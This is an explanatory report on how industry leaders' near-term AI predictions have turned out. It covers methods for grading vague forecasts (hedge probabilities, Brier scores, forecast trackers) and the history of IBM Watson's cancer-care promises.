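# How near-term AI predictions by industry leaders have turned out

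## Who makes these predictions, and what kinds are there?

People who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies often publicly predict what the technology will do and by when. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that underlie modern AI, predicted that such networks would outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, within five years. Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, promised in 2019 that a million driverless taxis would be on the road the following year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. All three dates had passed by December 2026, so the predictions can now be compared with what happened.

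The industry leaders are founders, executives and chief scientists of companies that build or sell AI. Besides Musk and Amodei, they include Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Kevin Weil, its chief product officer in early 2025; and Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software firm Salesforce. Hinton is known as an academic, but he was working at Google when he made his remark. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, grades forecasts by industry leaders and by outsiders such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who made a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano about a mathematics contest. Outsiders' forecasts are a useful comparison, but outsiders have no product to sell and no say over when one ships.

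### What the claims are about

A *dated claim* is a public statement that something will happen by a stated or clearly implied date. In *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, Morris (2024) quotes Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Many confident statements about AI have no such date. For example, Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that AI agents "will eventually feel like virtual co-workers", but he gave no date by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

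Some dated claims are about capability and others are about deployment. A *capability claim* predicts what an AI system will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. In June 2025, for example, Altman forecast that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights", and one such system in one laboratory would make that forecast true. A *deployment claim* predicts how widely people will use AI, or what its use will change, such as jobs, output or traffic. An example is Amodei's view that AI will displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. According to Fortune (2026), he puts the figure at only half because he thinks human-level AI will take a while to spread through society once it exists.

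Capability claims are easier to check when there is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, can serve as a benchmark. Its maximum score is 42, and the cutoff for a gold medal in 2025 was 35. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reviewed a survey whose participants had forecast scores on five benchmarks. Such forecasts leave little room for dispute about whether they came true. The rule that decides whether a prediction came true is its *resolution criterion*, and ideally someone sets it in advance. For the olympiad bet, AI Forecast Ledger's criterion is that an AI built before the contest must reach the gold cutoff under competition conditions.

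Many of the claims from 2025 are about *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input. In an example from Weil, an agent told to book a hotel room would search, compare prices, fill in the form and pay. Newport's *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* quotes Weil as saying that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT began "doing things in the real world for you". Leaders do not always use the word so strictly. In February 2025 Altman described a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but said it would need "lots of human supervision and direction". Whether agents arrived on time depends partly on whether a system like that counts as an agent.

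### Two claims in one sentence

According to the podcast Data Skeptic, Hinton spoke at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He told the audience that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on data.) The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no pushback from the other researchers on stage. Gans has since divided the remark into a prediction, that AI would do the diagnostic work, and a prescription, that medical schools should stop training people to do it. He thinks Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but that much of what the prescription depended on was outside his field.

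The remark combines a capability claim, that AI will read scans better than doctors, with a deployment claim, that we will therefore need fewer doctors. Either could be true without the other. Researchers can test the capability claim by comparing AI with a panel of radiologists on a set of scans, without changing anything in a hospital. The deployment claim depends on much more. Reading scans would have to make up most of the job, regulators and insurers would have to accept a machine's reading, and hospitals would have to avoid ordering many more scans once each one became cheaper to read.

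Whether Hinton's forecast counts as correct depends on which of its claims is tested. AI Forecast Ledger summarises the forecast as deep learning outperforming radiologists, but judges it by whether demand for radiologists, or their number, had fallen by about 2021. That is a reasonable test of his advice to stop training radiologists, though it doesn't measure how well the software read scans.

There is also some doubt about the deadline for Hinton's prediction. Most retellings give only five years, but a resident physician writing in The New Republic quotes the rest of his remark, in which he allowed that "it might be 10 years". A contributor to the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* used the ten-year figure and put the deadline at November 2026.

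Altman made a similar double claim in January 2025, when he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The first part could come true without the second, since a company could use agents for real tasks for a year without any visible change in what it produces. Amodei's coding prediction is ambiguous in a different way. It belongs with the deployment claims because the share of code written by AI is a fact about use, although it sounds like a statement about what AI can do. He also did not say whether he meant Anthropic's code or everybody's.

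### Predictions, targets, conditions and hedges

A prediction is what the speaker expects to happen, and if it fails, it counts against the speaker's judgement. A target is what a company is trying to achieve. Managers often set targets they expect to miss about half the time, because people achieve less when the target is easy, so a missed target may reflect badly on the engineering but hardly at all on the forecasting. Targets are still some evidence of what a company expects, since few companies announce a date they believe is impossible. But a company has more control over whether it meets a target than over whether a prediction about the world comes true, because it can move staff and money towards the goal and usually decides what counts as reaching it.

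OpenAI's research goals are the clearest example. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported both as aims, along with his warning that OpenAI "may totally fail" at them. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying he would rather define the automated researcher than find a definition of artificial general intelligence that satisfies everyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Information, however, reported the same dates as Pachocki's "very specific prediction". A reader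 of that account would judge OpenAI more harshly than the company's own words justify.

Musk's claims about self-driving mix predictions, targets and conditions. In October 2016, he described a drive from Los Angeles to New York without driver input as a goal for the next year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *All new Teslas will come with self-driving hardware, Musk says*. In July 2025, he predicted that Tesla would "probably" offer autonomous ride hailing to "probably half the population of the U.S." by the end of the year. He then called this a target and added a condition: "That's at least our goal subject to regulatory approvals" (Michigan Public, *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies*, 2025). On the same call, he made a separate claim about the technology: "We'll technically be able to do it" (Hetzner, *Tesla sells off after Elon Musk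 scraps his 2025 sales growth target*, 2025).

It would be unfair to mark a conditional claim of this kind as simply wrong if regulators had refused a finished product. But the condition excuses the speaker only if it actually prevented the predicted outcome, and a company that has not yet built the product cannot blame the regulator. Sometimes the speaker gives up the excuse in advance, as Musk did at Tesla's investor event in April 2019 when he distinguished technical from regulatory hurdles and predicted that Tesla would clear both. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes him as expecting regulatory approval "at least at some point next year", and over a million robotaxis "next year for sure". *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following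 year, meaning that the car's software would drive with no person responsible for watching the road or ready to take over.

A *hedge* is a word such as "may", "probably" or "plausible" that signals less than certainty without giving a number. Altman wrote in a June 2025 post that 2026 "will likely see" novel insights from AI and that 2027 "may see" robots doing real-world tasks, so a reader can tell which he thought likelier, though not by how much. Amodei gave a number instead when he was asked about the benefits of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in March 2025. He predicted models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence. No single outcome can refute either a "may" or a 70%, but others can check a forecaster's record over many predictions if those predictions come with numbers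 rather than hedges.

A hedged prediction that fails is still weak evidence against the speaker's judgement. When the head of the company that makes the agents writes "we believe" that they "may" join the workforce this year, readers can reasonably assume the company sees this as more than a logical possibility.

Retellings also tend to drop hedges, so anyone grading these predictions needs the original wording. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei says of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", but says only that "we may be" there in twelve months for essentially all code. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) had him saying that AI will be writing all code by the same time next year. Ten months later, the magazine reported the 90% claim as "up to 90%" within six to nine months,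 which is both softer and later than what he told the Council. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) likewise changed Altman's "may" to "will" in its opening sentence, directly under a caption that quoted him correctly.

### The main claims

| Speaker | Claim | Made | Due | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the outside | Capability; prediction | The New Republic |
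| Musk | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without driver input | October 2016 | 2017 | Capability; target | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Musk | Over a million robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | Deployment; prediction | Inverse |
| Musk | AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Capability; hedged | Morris |
| Altman | First agents join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Deployment; hedged | Altman |
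| Weil | ChatGPT does real-world chores such as paperwork and bookings | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | Capability; prediction | Newport |
| Benioff | Agents start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars | Early 2025 | Soon; no date | Deployment; prediction | Newport |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Deployment; prediction | Council on Foreign Relations |
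| Amodei | AI writes essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Deployment; hedged | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Amodei | Models match Nobel Prize winners across many fields | March 2025 | 2027 to 2029 | Capability; 70–80% confidence | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Altman | Systems that work out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Capability; hedged | Altman |
| Altman | Robots that do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 | Capability; hedged | Altman |
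| Musk | Autonomous ride hailing for half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Deployment; hedged, conditional, also a target | Michigan Public |
| Altman, Pachocki | Automated AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Capability; target | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Altman, Pachocki | True automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Capability; target | TechRadar |
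| Amodei | AI displaces half of entry-level knowledge workers | January 2026 | Within five years | Deployment; prediction | Fortune |
| Tesla | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | October 2026 | 2027 | Deployment; prediction | Lambert |

None of these claims specifies a benchmark or a score. They also come from very few people, all of whom make news with their statements, so the table is not a random sample of what the industry expects. Other collections are more slanted. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists only failures, 29 of them, and allows one entry per person, so it can't be used to work out how often leaders are right. It counts an old forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as a failure, although it notes that the forecast was an explicit estimate of probabilities and not a promise.

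### Who plans around them

Predictions like Hinton's may have steered some medical students away from radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* surveyed 101 students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had ever considered radiology, 18 no longer did, and 11 of those gave AI as the reason. These numbers are small, and the students were reacting to AI in general, not to any one speech. The physician in The New Republic, who was in college in 2016, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. A French study, *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology*, attributes lasting mistrust among students to experts' enthusiastic statements, and notes that radiology fell from the most attractive specialty in France in 2012 to seventh in 2017. Part of that fall may well have come before the statements, since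 the only one the study dates is from 2016.

Investors seem harder to impress. Tesla's shares dropped 3.9% on the day of the million-robotaxi promise, Fortune (2019) reported. They opened 9% down after the July 2025 call, although weak results and a withdrawn sales forecast contributed heavily to that drop. Hetzner quotes Gene Munster, an investor and longtime Tesla optimist, who had wanted to hear how many cars would be running by the end of the quarter and when the human monitor would leave the vehicle, details that would make Tesla's predictions easier to check.

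Employers may mistake a claim about what AI can do for a forecast of how many staff they will need. Newport cites an example from the educator Sal Khan, who had heard that AI agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of the staff at a call centre. A manager who takes this to mean that agents will replace those staff may stop hiring too early.

Governments hear these forecasts directly from people with an interest in policy. In the conversation where he made his coding prediction, Amodei also argued that export controls on advanced chips were "quite essential". OpenAI says people everywhere need to understand the likely course of AI to have a say in it, and it wants governments to require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

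## How can a vague statement be turned into one that can be scored?

The leaders' claims come without a test or a score, so anyone who grades them has to write the resolution criterion afterwards, when they already know what happened. They can then pick, even unintentionally, the criterion that gives the verdict they expect. It helps to work in a fixed order. The grader finds the exact words and their context, lists what they could mean, chooses a criterion and a source of data, turns any hedge into a range of probabilities, judges the claim as things stood on its date, and publishes the reasoning. Musk's April 2024 guess about AI smarter than any one human is a good worked example because almost every part of it is vague.

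### The exact words and their readings

Musk made the guess in a live audio interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Gary Marcus, a scientist and AI sceptic, quoted the whole passage in an open letter published the next day, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk began with "My guess is" and based the claim on breakthroughs in software and the growth of AI hardware, which he put at at least tenfold a year.

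HeraldLIVE (2024) reports a second answer from the same interview. Asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or beats people in all areas, Musk suggested defining it as AI smarter than the smartest human, which he expected "probably next year, within two years". A grader who knows only the famous sentence will miss both this definition and the later deadline of April 2026.

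"Smarter than any one human" has at least three readings. It could mean that no single person could answer as wide a range of hard questions as well as the AI does. It could mean that the AI is at least as good as the best human at every mental task, so that it matches or beats the best chess player at chess and the best novelist at writing novels. Or it could mean that the AI can do, unaided, whatever a capable person can do at a computer.

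### A criterion and a source of data

For the breadth reading, a fair criterion is that an AI available by the end of 2025 outscores experts on a wide set of difficult exam questions. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a site that tracks three well-known AI forecasters, cites results on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. People with PhDs average roughly 65% on it, and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 87.7%. On this reading Musk was more or less right, although the benchmark covers only science and the 65% is an average rather than the best human score.

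The best-at-everything reading fails if some people still beat every AI at even one mental task, which can be a children's video game such as Pokémon. The AI Prophecy Index reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had publicly shown an AI playing a long, open-ended game of Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old.

If the guess is read as a claim about work, it can be scored with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI fails at it about half the time. The best figure in early 2026 was around 12 hours. A system that often fails at a two-day job cannot do whatever a capable person can, so the guess was wrong on this reading too.

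A verdict can depend on which data the grader uses, as well as on how the grader reads the prediction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that big technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. The AI Prophecy Index marks this as confirmed based on the combined cloud-computing revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, though it notes that the companies may not report AI revenue separately. Much of that cloud revenue comes from ordinary data storage and web hosting, so a stricter grader would have left the claim unresolved.

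### What number is "probably"?

The best-known attempt to put numbers on such words comes from American intelligence. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent, who worked on the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35, but a senior State Department reader had assumed they were much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

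Kent then drew up a table in which "probable" means 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "likely" and "we believe" mean the same thing. He gave no number to "possible", "may" or "might", and wanted writers to use them only when they could not estimate the odds. Altman's January 2025 sentence about agents in the workforce contains both "we believe" and "may", so a grader who gave it a single percentage would be making the number up.

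"Probably" is easier to turn into a number. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) cites a survey in which the median reading was 70%, with a spread of about 13 points. A table of official terms in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) puts "probable" at 55–80%, and NATO's scale, reproduced in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, puts "likely" at 60–90%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions that found broad agreement on most of them, though notably not on "possible". Individual readers still differ, and *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* points out that one person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%.

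A range of 60% to 90% therefore seems reasonable for Musk's "probably". However, *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, by Spencer Greenberg and Travis M., quotes a 2024 post in which Musk said he generally aims for the date by which an event is 50% likely, so that half his predictions should be late. Tangen's listeners could not have guessed this from the word "probably", so 50% is best treated as the most lenient reading.

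### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast for an event that did not happen scores (0.75 − 0)², or about 0.56.

| "Probably" means | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
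| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If Musk's guess missed, it scores worse than a 50% forecast at every probability from 60% up. One bad score proves little, though, because a forecaster whose 75% forecasts come true exactly 75% of the time will still score 0.56 on the rest. An average over many forecasts is more informative. Suppose an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to state one's real belief. For events that happen 75% of the time, saying 75% gives an average of about 0.19, saying 90% gives 0.21, and saying 50% gives 0.25.

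A grader who has to guess *p* from a word can only report a range of scores, because a single score to two decimal places would suggest more precision than the grader has. Amodei's forecast of "70 or 80 percent" for models at Nobel level is much easier to score because it states the probability. His Brier score will be between 0.49 and 0.64 if the forecast fails and between 0.04 and 0.09 if it succeeds.

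A bet can also put a number on a vague prediction. Marcus made one with Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that a panel would judge whether AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those stakes, Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus has also twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, and says Musk never replied.

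### Judging at the date

By the end of 2025, Musk's guess had come true on the breadth reading and failed on the other two. The breadth reading is hard to defend because he spoke of "the smartest human" in the same interview. It also fits poorly with what he said at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of that year and would exist "no later than next year", so he evidently didn't think it existed already. AI Forecast Ledger also marks the guess as missed.

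On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, a post of 2 September, compares this with Musk's earlier statement and argues that he essentially just pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. The date did move, but the claim also changed in other ways, so it should have its own entry and its own criterion. The new claim leaves out physical work. It also has no "guess" or "probably" in it, so a miss would count more heavily against it. And it is easier to test, because one digital task that people still do better at the end of 2027 would refute it.

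Three weeks later, Musk was less definite about the date. He told the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would beat "all fields" by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest", as Mehta (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Musk's timeline shrank between 2017 and 2024. During that period he also made a claim about AGI by 2029, which Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Since 2024 the date has moved later, while staying about one to two years away, although Mehta describes the timeline as one that keeps shrinking.

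| Said in | What AI will do | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform humans at everything | About 2030 to 2040 | Mehta |
| 2022 | Reach AGI | 2029 | Wadhwa and Marcus |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Probably around the end of 2025, or "within two years" | Marcus; HeraldLIVE |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026, 2027 at the latest | World Economic Forum |
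| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Marcus |
| September 2026 | Beat all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Mehta |

Someone who gives this many dates has a good chance of getting one nearly right. If AI of this kind arrives in 2029, people could quote the 2022 claim as foresight, so a grader has to record every date as the speaker gives it.

### How existing trackers grade

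AI Forecast Ledger publishes a grading rule for each claim, with links to archived evidence and a history of changes. It demoted its entry on Hinton's radiology forecast the day after adding it, and settled on a verdict a week later. Two AI models check verdicts blind. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts. Yudkowsky's forecast about the mathematics olympiad was a hit, and the four by industry leaders (Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman) were all misses.

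The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids vague wording by giving each of its forecasts a named event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away, so that it can be graded. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, the report had 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses by its own count. A partial is a forecast that was broadly right but failed a specific condition, such as the right event at the wrong size. The hit rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 57% if each counts as half a hit. For the 2025 batch, which had two hits, five partials and three misses, the two rates are 20% and 45%. AI Forecast Ledger has no partial category, so its rate of one in five is not comparable with either kind of rate.

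In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a different form. He worded most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a given year and has reviewed them every January since. Such a prediction comes true if nothing happens before that year, so it is easier to get right than a prediction that something will happen. It can still be informative when the rest of the industry expects the event soon. Brooks recalls that some people took great offence when he wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%.

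Brooks has also changed his scoring rules. About seven years in, he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for products that look like what he said would take much longer but are not what everyone had promised. His example is the taxi service Waymo, whose cars have no driver but can take commands from remote staff. This category lets him keep credit for predictions that a stricter grader might mark wrong. In August 2026 he made one prediction harder to satisfy, that fifty big US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, by agreeing to count services like Waymo as driverless. He then declared the prediction correct with well over a year to go. He is very likely right, but a grader should wait until the deadline to score it.

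On question platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, someone writes a question with rules for settling it before users enter probabilities on Metaculus or trade on the answer on Manifold. The resulting forecasts suit Brier scoring. ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with expert human forecasters, takes some of its questions from both platforms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Even so, Metaculus recommends that anyone comparing track records commit to a method beforehand. The platforms are also limited as a way to grade executives, because they record how likely their users think an event is, not how sure the executive was.

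| Tracker | Whose forecasts | Who grades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | Leaders and outsiders | The site, with two AI models as a check | 1 hit, 4 misses |
| State of AI Report | The authors' own | The authors | 33 hits, 13 partials, 23 misses |
| Brooks | His own | Brooks | Each dated forecast marked accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic |
| Greenberg and Travis M. | Musk's, on all subjects | The authors, with a public spreadsheet | 7 of 43 on time |
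| Metaculus and Manifold | Users' | Administrators or the question's author | Scores for users, not for executives |

### Selection, stakes and repeats

Some collections cannot record a success, such as the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), whose only labels are "falsified" and "open". The archive also treats loose statements as predictions. It lists Mark Zuckerberg's description of "one of our goals for the next five to ten years" as a failed forecast, and it assigns a deadline of 2021, which Andrew Ng never gave, to his remark that AI could probably automate certain tasks "either now or in the near future". State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* has the opposite bias. It opens with a forecast about data centres and elections that State of AI Report had graded only partly correct.

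Selecting predictions by fame biases the score even where both outcomes are possible. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, some of which are famous because they failed. Hinton's remark about radiologists would probably get less attention today if hospitals had stopped hiring them. Suppose that half of all leaders' dated claims come true, and that a failed claim is four times as likely as a successful one to become famous. A list of famous claims would then contain one success for every four failures, the same ratio as in the ledger. Greenberg and Travis M. tried to limit this effect by searching Musk's posts for words such as "predict" and "will" as well as looking through news stories. They admit that press coverage may still have made his failures easier to find.

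Many graders have a stake in the results. The State of AI Report tells readers to treat its partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". Brooks runs a robot company. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that AI had solved approximately none of the ten challenges he had set, and he has money and his reputation at stake in that count. One of the two models that AI Forecast Ledger uses for checking is Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, though the ledger still marked Musk's forecast as missed.

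A grader has to decide how to count repeated claims. If someone says "next year" every year for ten years and is right the tenth time, counting every statement gives one hit in ten, while counting only the first gives a single miss by nine years. Of Musk's 43 predictions, 17 concern Tesla or cars, and only two of those came true on time, so the treatment of repeats could change his total considerably. Revisions raise a similar problem. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted in January 2026 that AI would manage 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year, then raised the figure to over 100 hours in March. A result of 50 hours would make the first forecast too low and the second too high. The fairest rule is probably to count one claim per speaker and event in the headline figure and list the repeats and revisions beside it.

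### How much does one hit in five establish?

Even if the selection were perfect, one hit in five settled forecasts would tell us very little about how often such forecasts come true. Suppose the five are independent draws from a large pool in which a fixed share come true. A share of about 0.5% would give a 2.5% chance of at least one hit, and a share of 72% would give a 2.5% chance of at most one. These are the ends of the usual 95% interval, so the result is consistent with any rate from about 0.5% to 72%. The leaders' record of no hits in four is consistent with any rate up to about 60%.

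Larger samples give narrower intervals. Musk's 7 out of 43 gives an interval of roughly 7% to 31%, which excludes the 50% he says he aims for. The State of AI Report's 33 full hits out of 69 give about 36% to 60%. These intervals don't overlap, but the two sets of forecasts differ in subject and difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that one forecaster is more skilled. The calculation also doesn't correct for biased selection, and the forecasts aren't really independent, since a single delay at Tesla can make several of Musk's wrong at once. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than these intervals.

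## What became of the promises for IBM Watson and the 2016 chatbots?

The claims executives made for IBM's Watson and the chatbots of 2016 are old enough to judge. In both cases a company had a working product and expected it to do much more within a few years.

### From a quiz show to cancer

Watson was a computer system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The show's clues can be about anything and often depend on wordplay, so looking up keywords isn't enough. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and buzzed in only when, by its estimate, the best one was likely enough to be right. David Ferrucci, its lead scientist, warned others at IBM that Watson found patterns in words and predicted answers, and was not an "all-purpose answer box" for business, but he later said this "wasn't the marketing message," according to Advisory Board (2021).

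Shortly after the win, IBM announced that it would offer Watson for medical use (IEEE Spectrum, *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*). Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, called health care the company's "moon shot" and said she was "absolutely positive" about it, but gave no date. In October 2013, IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston presented the Oncology Expert Advisor, software that would interpret patients' records and the medical literature to help doctors choose treatments. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that it was part of a wider hospital programme to dramatically reduce deaths from eight types of cancer.

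Rometty later made predictions with deadlines. In October 2016 she said she expected Watson to have more than a billion users by the end of 2017 (Taft, 2016, *IBM Hosted a Big Party for Watson*). At Davos in January 2017 she said that by the end of that year Watson "will have figured out what causes 80% of cancers in the world" (Kuo, 2017, *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty*).

### The MD Anderson project

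The Houston project was over by the time Rometty spoke at Davos. IBM had stopped supporting it on 1 September 2016. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes a University of Texas audit, which found that no doctor was using the system to treat patients and no other hospital had piloted it. The project cost about $62 million. Almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval, according to CIO.

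The audit covered management and purchasing and did not assess whether the software worked. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that IBM called the pilot a success. The spending is therefore better evidence of a badly run project than of bad medical advice.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, gave a more technical account to the medical news site STAT, whose September 2017 investigation appears in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, which are full of abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand. Schlingman, writing for the laboratory-news site Dark Daily, cites a paper on the project which reports that Watson was 90–96% accurate on clear concepts in the records but only 63–65% on others. Chin said the biggest obstacle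 was having too few comparable patients. Even a hospital with 10,000 lung cancer cases has few in each group once it divides them by drug response and side effects.

### Why the quiz skill did not carry over

Watson for Oncology, the product IBM sold to hospitals, was a separate system developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and Watson listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). A couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors had decided which treatments got which colour. Watson also searched the literature, but only for articles to show alongside the recommendation. It therefore did not choose treatments using the skill that had won *Jeopardy!*, finding an answer in a mass of text.

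Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The study it cited in support was about patients whose cancer had spread there, and Watson could not explain the choice.

Good oncologists often disagree about treatment, whereas a quiz clue has one accepted answer. STAT's reporters watched Sloan Kettering doctors decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. No good trial covered the case, and one doctor wondered whether Watson should recommend any option without evidence, but the doctors had to choose. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to a trial. His defence of the advice is reasonable, but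 it means that hospitals were buying the opinions of one American cancer centre. The training also didn't use patients' outcomes, so it could not correct Watson's advice when a favoured treatment worked badly.

The right treatment for a cancer can also change. Guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed within a week of one conference presentation, and Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, admitted that updating the system was a struggle. After nearly six years of work, Watson covered seven types of cancer. By August 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or shrunk their Watson cancer projects, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot.

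In July 2018 STAT published details of slides that IBM's deputy chief health officer for Watson had presented the previous summer. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* reports that IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The slides traced the problem to training on a few hypothetical patients and on the advice of a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes one example, in which a man was bleeding severely and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. Hypothetical patients have only the complications that their creators think of, so training on them could miss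 a case like this.

IBM maintained that Watson's advice drew on real patients' data, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). The bad advice does not seem to have hurt anyone, since *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reported no harm to patients.

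### What the agreement studies measured

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, the share of cases in which Watson and a hospital's doctors chose the same treatment. A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies with rates from 23.2% to 95.83%. Rates were generally lower for older patients, advanced disease and hospitals with limited access to the recommended treatments. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer in India and 76% for breast cancer in Thailand. A Danish hospital found agreement in only about a third of cases and decided not to buy the system.

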